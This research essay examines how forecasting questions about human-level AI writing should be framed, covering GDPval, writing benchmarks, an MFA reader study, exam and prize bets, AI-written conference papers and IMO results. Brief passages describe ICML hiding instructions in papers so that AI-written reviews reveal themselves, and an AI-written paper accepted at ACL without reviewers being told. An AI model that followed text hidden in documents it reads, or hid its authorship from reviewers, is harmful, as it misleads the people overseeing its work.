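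The task instructions also contain nearly everything the writer needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily for longer ones. The high overall score is therefore good evidence of how models perform on well-specified assignments of a few hours, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on less defined work, such as a market study for a client who hasn't decided what to ask.

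A win rate also doesn't measure how badly a model loses. Other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They considered about 29% of its documents bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that could have done serious harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of these comparisons, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work.

GDPval may no longer be a reliable resolution source. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, doesn't include GDPval in its professional-work results. In November, OpenAI reported its results on GDPval v2, which IBTimes UK describes as an internal follow-up, as gains over earlier models. Without the earlier models' scores, those gains can't resolve a question about parity with professionals.

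Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It uses model judges to compare the models' work and converts the results into Elo ratings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company changed the scale in June 2026 so that the professionals' documents had a rating of about 1,000. Claude Fable 5 had 1,818 and GPT-5.5 had 1,531. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should win about 95% of comparisons with professionals, but OpenAI had published a figure of 84.9% wins or ties in April. The gap may exist because the two tests used different judges and gave the model different tools, or because a rating can exaggerate a lead when it rests mostly on comparisons between models. A question with a threshold of 90% would have resolved yes on GDPval-AA and no on OpenAI's version.

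The scale has since changed again. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the top three could easily be chance. The ratings no longer show where professionals stand. A forecasting question about when a model would reach "1,500 on GDPval-AA" would have changed its meaning twice in a year.

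### Tests of longer writing and research reports

Several public benchmarks test writing more directly than GDPval, but they don't compare models with people. WritingBench uses a model to score texts against criteria written for each request. EQ-Bench Longform has a model plan a story and write it chapter by chapter, and another model grades the result. Both are useful for ranking models on the same kind of task, but their scores don't show whether a model has reached human level.

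DeepResearch Bench scores research reports relative to a reference report, but in its original 2025 version, the reference reports came from an AI system. A score of 50 therefore means that a report is as good as that system's, and doesn't show how it compares with an analyst's.

AA-Briefcase is closer to the six-week market study. It has 91 tasks across four simulated multi-week projects, with thousands of source files such as emails, interview transcripts and board papers. Artificial Analysis combines a rubric with separate comparisons of analytical quality and presentation, which prevents good formatting from hiding weak analysis. But models receive standard versions of earlier work instead of continuing from their own, so a mistake in the first week can't spoil the report in the third. The scale is also anchored to a model, with GPT-5.5 set at 1,000.

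To use any of these as a standard for human-level writing, someone would have to pay professionals to do a sample of the tasks and have the same judges grade their work. The threshold could then be the professionals' average score.

### Trained writers and three kinds of AI text

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, made such a comparison for literary prose. They recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content.

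In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, excluding the original passages that the writers and models had to imitate. They made a separate version of the model for each author.

Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order and chose one, with no ties allowed. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that captured its style better. The readers were the 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

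The study reports its results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the AI. These are easy to misread. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and the share of choices for the AI is

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI about 27% of the time, not 12%. The table gives both figures.

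| Readers and criterion | Instructions only: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred AI prose to that of trained writers, while MFA-trained readers preferred the writers' prose. A question that asked whether readers would prefer AI prose would therefore have resolved yes or no depending on which group judged it. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

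One explanation is that the experts noticed faults that other readers missed. MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose passages that a commercial detector rated as clearly AI-generated, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such passages. Fine-tuning removed most of the telltale features, and the share of AI passages that the detector recognised fell from 97% to 3%.

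The experts also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For judgments of quality before fine-tuning, it was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, this means that two MFA-trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%. The general readers' preference for the AI is still statistically clear because there were so many of them, but it is an average of very different tastes, and a sample from a different public could prefer the human writing.

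The results for fine-tuned models are imperfect evidence about human-level writing. The models were trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 passages. Imitating a famous author also suits a model, and few novelists do it for a living. A 450-word passage requires no plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative without human help. These models are now old, so the 27% is a poor guide to how current models would do with instructions alone. The difference between the two groups of readers will stay relevant for longer, because question writers have to decide whose preference counts before they can set a threshold.

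### Choosing the human standard

"Human level" can refer to an average adult, a working professional or the best writers in a field. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #1*, a market on the delay between benchmark success and human-level language skills, mixes these standards. Its creator listed abilities that a human-level model should "definitely" have, and traders had to assume that the list would grow. The table shows some of these abilities.

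| Required ability | Human standard it implies |
|---|---|
| Write long fiction in any genre and format | As successful with critics and buyers as human fiction |
| Write essays for any language-focused undergraduate course | A student who passes |
| Answer basic knowledge questions | The average college graduate |
| Handle written communication in general | Most people |
| Do all of this in the ten languages most used online | Almost nobody |

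The list also includes doing a literature review, filling out forms and writing fiction that the market's creator finds moving. One trader objected that "zero humans" could write long fiction in any desired genre, and added that GPT-3 could do it almost as well as an average graduate. The creator answered that the question didn't require an AI exactly equal to a person. A model would be acceptable if, for example, fine-tuning could make it write very good plays in one style and it stayed at human level on most other tasks.

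This answer makes the fiction requirement easier to meet, but the objection still applies to the list as a whole. Some people can do any given item, but nobody can do all of them in ten languages. A model that met the whole list would be more versatile than any human writer, and one that failed only in Japanese might still write better English than most people. A better design would give each ability its own question and comparison group.

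The conditions people work under matter as much as the choice of people. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 per passage and set no time limit. A fixed fee pays no more for an excellent passage than for an adequate one, so criteria could require a bonus for each win. Patwardhan and colleagues relied on professionals' own estimates of how long tasks took, which other experts then checked. If a question allows professionals eight hours, someone should record how long they actually work.

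Resolution criteria also need to specify which tools the human writers may use. Denying an analyst a spreadsheet or internet access makes the human standard artificially weak. But if the analyst drafts the report with a chatbot, the test compares a model with a person using a similar model. Question writers who want to measure unaided human writing now have to prohibit AI assistance explicitly and enforce the ban, for example through supervised writing sessions.

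### Parity with whom, and whether ties count

Winning half of comparisons with average adults is a different milestone from winning half with professionals. Suppose readers prefer a professional's report to an average adult's 90% of the time, which is a gap of about 382 points under the Elo formula. A model that matches the average adult would then win only 10% of its comparisons with professionals, and would have to gain 382 points to match them.

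The time between the two milestones depends on the pace of progress. On GDPval, the increase from 47.6% to 84.9% is a gain of about 317 Elo points in roughly seven months, if ties count as wins. At that pace, the milestones would be less than nine months apart. If progress in prose were a third as fast, they would be more than two years apart. A forecast for "human-level writing" that doesn't specify the comparison group could refer to either date.

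The treatment of ties can also change the answer. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties separately. Suppose a model wins 35% of its comparisons with professionals, ties 20% and loses 45%:

| Rule | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Only wins count | 35% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 45% |
| A tie counts as a win | 55% |

If ties count as wins, a model can pass a 50% threshold while losing more often than it wins. Two equally good writers who tie 20% of the time each win 40%, so each scores 60%. Parity is then 60%, and it rises with the share of ties. Counting a tie as half a win keeps parity at 50% however many ties there are. The alternative is to require judges to pick a winner, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

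The rule for counting ties matters less when a model is far ahead. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons and lost 15.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless judges declared ties in about 70% or more of them. *Joules-to-GDP* credits a model with the full economic value of a task when it ties, which is more than a test of parity requires. This is reasonable if a client would accept either document, but it measures usefulness rather than which writer is better.

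### How many comparisons a test of parity needs

A measured win rate differs from the true one by chance. For n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate. Near parity, p is 0.5, and a margin of 5 percentage points requires

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

With 100 comparisons, the margin is almost 10 points.

Even with a small margin of error, a question has to define what counts as passing. If the rule is a win rate of at least 50% in the test, a model exactly equal to professionals has about an even chance of passing, however large the test. If the test has to show that the model is better than professionals, the model needs a win rate of about 55% over 385 comparisons. A question writer might instead accept a model as equal once the test rules out a true win rate below 45%. With 385 comparisons, an equal model would pass only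 half the time, and raising its chance to 80% takes about 785.

These figures apply only if every comparison is independent, and comparisons rarely are. Ten judges who read the same pair of reports will tend to agree, because one of the reports really is better. The usual correction divides the number of judgements by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per pair, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated verdicts to 1 for identical ones. If ten judges each read the same 40 pairs and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 400 judgements are then equivalent to about 108 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to more than 9. Adding judges wouldn't help much, because the test would still involve only 40 pairs. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 40 / 0.3 ≈ 133 independent judgements.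 Verdicts can also be correlated when each judge assesses many pairs, since one judge's dislike of bullet points affects all of that judge's verdicts.

The correction matters for one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' main results. After fine-tuning, MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, with a reported interval of about 52% to 63% that allows for similarities between one reader's judgements. But the 270 judgements cover only 90 pairs, each judged by three readers, and agreement between readers was high (kappa = 0.67). Using that value for ρ gives a design effect of 2.34, so the data are equivalent to about 115 independent judgements. The interval then widens to roughly 49% to 67%, which includes parity. The 90 pairs also contained only 30 different AI passages, which would widen it further. The experts' move away from their earlier preference for human writing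 is far too large to be chance, but their preference for the AI is less certain than the original interval suggests.

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues value the average professional document at $361 and the time to grade it at $86, based on median US wages. At those rates, a properly sized test with 385 separate tasks and one judge for each would cost about $172,000 and take some 3,300 hours of professional work. Having three judges read each pair would be somewhat cheaper, because writing costs more than judging. If ρ were 0.4, the test would need 231 tasks and 693 judgements and cost about $143,000.

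## Exams, peer review and book sales as the test

Commissioning enough long reports for a reliable comparison can cost well over $100,000, but some kinds of long writing already have judges. Teachers grade course papers, reviewers decide which research articles a conference accepts, and buyers decide which novels sell. A question writer can ask whether a model's work passes one of these tests. The students, researchers or novelists who normally face that test provide the human baseline.

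Exams, peer review and book sales suit long tasks because somebody else already arranges the reading. A research article can take months to write and a novel can take years, so nobody would commission hundreds of them for a forecasting question. Existing processes can also test parts of the job that a commissioned task usually leaves out, such as choosing a subject. But each institution selects for its own purposes. Teachers set exams to check whether students have learned what they were taught, workshop organisers need a programme of talks, and publishers want to make money.

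### Exams

In the winter of 2022–23, ChatGPT got a D on a midterm exam in labour economics by Bryan Caplan, an economist who is sceptical of AI. Caplan then made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the perplexity threshold. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students.
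- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six exams. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- Barnett can appeal against a flawed exam or an unfair grade to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist whom both accept. The arbiter can replace the exam with the next most recent one. If more than four exams drop out, the bet is off.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A, and only three students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He suspected at first that his blog post about the exam had entered the model's training data, so he tried an exam for a new course, for which he had written no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New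 Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

Caplan didn't concede, because he saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Traders on a market listed beside Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* at one time gave him 7%. If an AI gets an A on each exam with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of at least five As is

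P(at least 5 of 6) = p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p)

With p = 90%, this is 89%, so Caplan's estimate matches a belief that the AI would get an A about nine times in ten. The bet remains formally open until 2029, but after two As in 2023 it provides little information about when models will reach the standard.

That standard is also lower than an A suggests. GPT-4 got 3 points out of 10 on a question where, according to Caplan, it failed to apply basic supply and demand. It got full marks on two questions about what an author had argued. The A means it did as well as good students in one class. The exams also require answers of only two to six sentences, so they don't test long writing. A forecasting question about long writing could keep the same terms but replace the exams with term papers or dissertations.

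Caplan knew which answers came from the AI and had $500 at stake. He reported results that went against him, so there is no sign that he graded harshly to win, but the grades still depend on his views. On the second exam, GPT-4 lost a third of the marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because Caplan thought it greatly understated the case against the policy as a use of charitable money. One reader objected that he had taken off points for a political disagreement. Students who had attended the lectures would have known his view. A fairer test would mix the AI's answers with the students', remove the names, and have another instructor who teaches the same material grade them all.

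### Papers that AI systems wrote

In peer review, experts read a submitted paper and recommend whether a conference or journal should accept it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which also host smaller workshops with lower standards. Several groups have submitted AI-written papers since 2025.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs computer experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The other two papers did not meet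 the workshop's standard for acceptance.

Nobody edited the papers, but the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, the code ran and did what the paper described, and the formatting was correct. They argue that this only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers among others without it. They are right about the papers, but the selection also raised the success rate by discarding failed drafts, which is work a human author also has to do.

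Zochi, an AI research system developed by the company Intology, passed a harder test in 2025. Intology submitted one paper to the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for research on language processing, and the conference accepted it. The conference had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and the paper's final review score put it in the top 8.2%. Intology's staff chose the general research area, made the figures, verified the results and code, fixed minor errors and wrote the replies to reviewers. In its announcement, Intology doesn't mention telling the reviewers that an AI had written the paper.

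Agents4Science 2025, an online conference, required AI systems to be the main authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed the complete submissions, a human expert also read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

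| Venue | Submitted | Accepted | Human contribution | What reviewers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 workshop (The AI Scientist) | 3 | 1, then withdrawn | Selection at each stage, no editing | Some papers were AI-generated, but not which |
| ACL 2025 main conference (Zochi) | 1 | 1 | Research area, figures, checks, small fixes, replies to reviewers | Not stated |
| Agents4Science 2025 | 315 | 48 | Varied, declared by the submitters | AI was the main author of every paper |

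Agents4Science shows how much human help can matter. Submitters reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the complete submissions, but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The conference accepted roughly 7 of these 59 submissions, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the rest. It had no category for human-written papers, so it doesn't show how AI papers compare with human ones.

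Journals have provided less evidence. Bianchi and colleagues note that journals and conferences prohibit AI co-authors, and that researchers often hide how they use AI. The resolution of a question about the first openly AI-authored journal article may therefore depend more on journal policy than on the article's quality.

### What an acceptance proves

A single acceptance means little without the acceptance rate and the number of attempts. The ICLR workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the three AI Scientist papers they had submitted and judged none good enough for the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The workshop accepted one of the AI Scientist's three papers, which is worse than average, although three average papers would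 get at most one acceptance 22% of the time.

Chance also plays a large part in acceptance at selective venues. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers. According to figures Yamada and colleagues cite, the second group rejected 52% of the papers the first had accepted, and accepted 17% of those it had rejected. If a system submitted six papers of the kind that one group rejects, the chance that another group would accept at least one is 1 − 0.83⁶ ≈ 67%. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a cost of $15 per paper for an early version of The AI Scientist, so a hundred submissions would cost only $1,500.

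The acceptance rate for a set of papers can also change even if their quality doesn't. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 25% of them, or 2,500. If another 5,000 worthless papers arrive and the conference keeps its 25% rate, it accepts 3,750 papers, nearly all from the original 10,000. The acceptance rate for the original papers rises from 25% to nearly 37.5%.

Resolution criteria can address most of this by fixing the number of papers in advance, counting every one, and comparing their scores with those of human submissions to the same venue in the same year. The threshold could be an average score at least as high as the human average. The AI Scientist looked like a success because one of its three papers was accepted, but it would probably have failed this test, since the other two were roughly in the bottom 30%.

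Some researchers have commissioned their own reviews instead of submitting papers to a venue. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in its first public run. Experts wrote a total of 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. This is a much larger sample than a workshop would allow, but commissioned reviewers don't have to decide whether a paper deserves one of a limited number of places.

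Others rely on AI reviewers, which is a different test. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers scored higher on average than papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Two AI reviewing systems gave the scores, and the ICLR comparison used only five accepted papers. The system that produced the papers also started from the problems and code of accepted papers, so people had already chosen what was worth studying.

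AI reviewers can be much harsher or much more lenient than human reviewers. *FARS* reports scores from one of those reviewing systems for three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist, which produced the workshop submissions. The scores averaged 2.40, and none reached 6. If these are the workshop papers, human reviewers had given one of them an average of 6.33. Yamada and colleagues' own automated reviewer is too lenient. Its overall accuracy is similar to that of human reviewers, but it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, three times the rate at which the second group of NeurIPS reviewers accepted papers that the first had rejected. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers also differed from each other, with GPT-5 giving the submissions an average of 2.30 out of 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving them 4.23. A question that requires "peer review" should therefore specify human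 reviewers.

### School essays and best-sellers

Katja Grace and colleagues included two writing milestones in their surveys of AI researchers. Asterisk lists them as "Write an essay for a high school history class", where the essay should receive high grades, and "Write a novel that becomes an NYT best-seller". The table shows the year by which the median respondent thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

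| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | Open |

Asterisk dates the essay milestone to 2023, so the researchers predicted the right year in 2016 but later changed their forecast. Their estimate for the novel moved 14 years closer between the two surveys. The Metaculus forecast for the first AI-generated best-seller, October 2029, was earlier still.

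The essay milestone was easy to judge because it refers to an ordinary school grade. The novel milestone is much harder to interpret. In Asterisk's wording, the novel has to become a best-seller, whereas the song milestone only requires a song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40. The novel milestone therefore depends on actual sales as well as the model's ability. A model could write a novel good enough for the best-seller list years before any publisher released and promoted one.

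Sales also depend on fame and marketing. Most published novels never reach a best-seller list, so a model that wrote as well as a typical novelist would almost certainly fail this test. But the first heavily advertised AI novel could pass because people were curious about it. Releasing more novels also raises the chance of passing. If each novel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the list, a publisher that released 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one best-seller.

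A publisher could remove fame from the comparison by releasing AI and human novels of the same genre under unknown pen names, with the same price and advertising budget, and comparing their sales. However, it would have to deceive its customers. A less troublesome test would have editors read AI and human manuscripts without author names and say which ones they would publish. If the publisher's management had agreed to the test, management could reveal the authors before anyone signed a contract. Editors do consider what will sell, but they judge this before any marketing takes place.

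### A bet on Pulitzer-calibre books

Some questions borrow an institution's reputation without using its decision. On 30 December 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list four that involve writing for readers:

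- engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious made-up facts;
- cogent and persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases;
- Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
- Oscar-calibre screenplays.

The AI has to write the books and screenplays with little or no human involvement. The other tasks include understanding new films and novels, learning video games, programming, converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does.

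A panel that both men accept decides whether a book is of Pulitzer calibre, so the book doesn't have to win the prize. This has advantages, since prize committees can exclude AI and choose only a few winners a year. The panel can also count an ability that nobody has demonstrated, provided that each task would require no more than about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. But the panel then has to make the judgement that an existing selection process was supposed to provide, with only a rough standard, "Pulitzer-calibre", and no procedure for applying it.

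The list also mixes human standards, from obituaries that many journalists could write to novels that very few people could. An AI that did the other seven tasks would still need to succeed at the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. The bet may therefore depend on one of the three hardest judgements, and Brundage could lose even if AI writes excellent obituaries and briefs.

Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even at these odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters once gave him a 17% chance. The deadline is still a year away, and the judges may take months to decide after that.

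### Hidden and declared authorship

An existing process such as peer review can resolve a question only if someone knows who wrote the text. Many accepted papers already contain signs of undeclared AI use. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, had accepted more than 100 papers with invented citations.

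An invented citation doesn't show that a model wrote the rest of the paper, because the researchers may only have asked it to compile the bibliography. But if a model writes an entire paper that passes review and nobody reports it, the forecasting question stays open after the event has happened. Hidden use also makes the human baseline harder to interpret, because models may have written parts of the "human" papers in the comparison.

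Disclosing that an AI wrote the text can bias the judge. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann on how disclosing AI use erodes trust. A reviewer who distrusts AI may give a paper a lower score than the same text would receive under a person's name. A reviewer who wants AI to succeed may give it a higher score.

Blind submission under an agreement with the organisers largely solves both problems. The organisers know which papers come from the model, the reviewers don't, and everyone learns which they were after the decision. Yamada and colleagues also obtained approval from a university ethics board, which matters because reviewers give up their time. If the researchers deposit the model's complete records with the organisers before submission, nobody can later exaggerate or conceal the human contribution.

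The method isn't perfectly blind. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that the workshop's reviewers knew some papers came from AI and could opt out of the experiment. Those who stayed may have been more open to AI than those who left. They may also have marked down papers that seemed machine-written, including human ones. The organisers could check for this by asking reviewers, after they had submitted their scores, which papers they suspected. If the human papers they suspected scored much lower than other human papers, suspicion might be lowering the scores, although weak papers may also be more likely to arouse it.

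### When institutions change their rules

A process used as a test, such as peer review, can change before the question resolves, and AI has already changed peer review a great deal. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review, limited monthly submissions per author.

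Reviewing has also become harder to keep up with. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of AI agents work on several scientific fields for a few weeks and estimated that they themselves would need months to review the results. They point out that publication systems rely on authors to check their work before anyone else sees it, which authors can't do if they generate more papers than they can read.

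Many reviewers now use AI. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that one analysis estimated that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 entirely. If the AI-written reviews were distributed randomly and each paper had three reviews, about half of the papers received at least one written by AI. The same article cites evidence that AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance rates. Acceptance may therefore be easier to get in 2026 than in 2020, and AI may have helped to decide it.

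AI conferences have taken opposite approaches to AI reviewing. In 2026, ICML banned AI for at least some of its reviewing and hid instructions in papers that made AI-written reviews include telltale phrases. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that ICML caught about 2% of authors, who also have to review, breaking the ban and rejected the papers they had submitted. AAAI provided AI reviews alongside human ones the same year, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) has a workshop with a separate track for AI-led papers. Under a loosely worded question, acceptance on that track could count as "an AI-written paper accepted at NeurIPS" even though the paper had competed only with other AI-led papers.

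Question writers can't stop an institution from changing its rules, but they can specify the process they require instead of just naming the institution. The criteria could require acceptance to a conference's main track, in competition with human papers, after at least three reviews by people. If the named conference no longer meets those conditions, the question could move to another that does, or to a panel of the conference's former reviewers using the old review form. A panel would cost money that relying on an existing review process was meant to save. This risk is greatest for questions that run for many years, while a question about next year's conference can rely on rules the organisers have already published.

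## Writing the fine print

Two forecasters can agree about how good models will be and still give different answers if one assumes the model may search the web and the other doesn't. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions and two thirds of Manifold's were significantly ambiguous, meaning the ambiguity changed his forecast by more than 10%. He named two typical omissions, web search and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer.

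These figures are one trader's impression. They are far above Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8% for questions on all subjects, but ambiguous questions are usually resolved anyway, because somebody chooses a reading. Suppose a question doesn't say whether the model may use web search, and a forecaster expects a 70% chance of success with it and 30% without it. If the two readings seem equally likely, the best forecast is 50%, which matches neither estimate.

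The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a two-day contest for school students, has led to disputes over most of the conditions below. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching a gold medal score by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. About 2,900 people traded on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which resolves yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has reached gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 systems from both companies solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

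### Which systems count

"An AI" can mean a single model or a model with software that gives it tools and checks its work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, varied by up to 11 percentage points depending on the surrounding software. Scores can differ even on a plain question-and-answer test. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% and suspected that different settings explained the gap, so a question with a threshold of 60% could have resolved either way depending on which score was used.

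People also often dispute whether an unreleased model counts. OpenAI reached gold with an experimental model that it didn't plan to release for months. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) therefore resolved no on 29 July, despite the two gold scores that month. Its creator had required public access mainly to keep information about the problems from reaching the model. A rule that nobody may change the system after seeing the problems would have done this directly, without excluding OpenAI's model.

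The criteria for a question about ability can allow any combination of models and tools, released or not, as long as independent organisers run the test. A question about what customers can buy should require public access and define it, for example as a minimum number of users.

### Attempts and selection

The criterion "the model solves the problem" doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and its errors are independent and spread across different wrong answers. A majority vote over 5 attempts is then right at least 68% of the time, and over 25 attempts at least 85%. Majority voting doesn't work for reports, since no two are alike, but a system can write ten drafts and choose one.

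Under Christiano's rules for the Olympiad, the system may produce many candidate proofs and pick its favourite, but it may submit only one. A company may not make a hundred attempts and report the one that wins gold. The system must do the selecting because recognising its own best draft is an ability that a client can use. A company that chooses after seeing the grades gets more chances to win without showing that the system has this ability.

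Companies can also select which results to publish. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who imagined a team leader submitting only the best of six students' solutions, or silently withdrawing the team if none was good enough. Tao declined to comment on any company's own result unless it had disclosed its methods beforehand. Criteria can require organisers to announce each test before it starts, and can count an unpublished result as a failure.

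### Help from people

A criterion that only says "written by an AI" still allows a person to supply the argument or rewrite the conclusion. On the public-access market, one trader cited a paper in which an older model had apparently solved enough problems for gold. The market's creator rejected this example because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He pointed out that any model could solve all six problems if the prompt gave it the solutions and asked it to repeat them.

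Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* asked whether an older model still counted if researchers had added new software around it after the contest. One trader thought it shouldn't count, and admitted to having a stake in the answer.

Some question writers limit the length of the prompt. One prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) requires a model to make a ten-hour text adventure game "from a one-paragraph high-level prompt". The limit keeps a person from designing the game, but even a one-sentence prompt can give away the answer to a maths problem or the main finding of a report.

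A better rule would treat instructions written before anyone has seen the task as part of the system, and anything added later as human help. Google gave its model general tips on Olympiad problems. The rule would allow those tips if Google wrote them before the contest, but it would exclude hints for particular problems. For reports, the criteria should also ban human editing after the model has finished, except for layout changes that the organisers apply to both sides.

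### Web access and spending

OpenAI's model had no internet access during the Olympiad. Banning the web makes sense for proofs, but writing a research report requires looking up sources. If a question simply allows "internet access", however, a model may paraphrase a published study, and an agent with an email account could hire an analyst. Question writers can address both problems by requiring confidential briefs, giving the model and the human writers the same sources, and forbidding them to consult other people.

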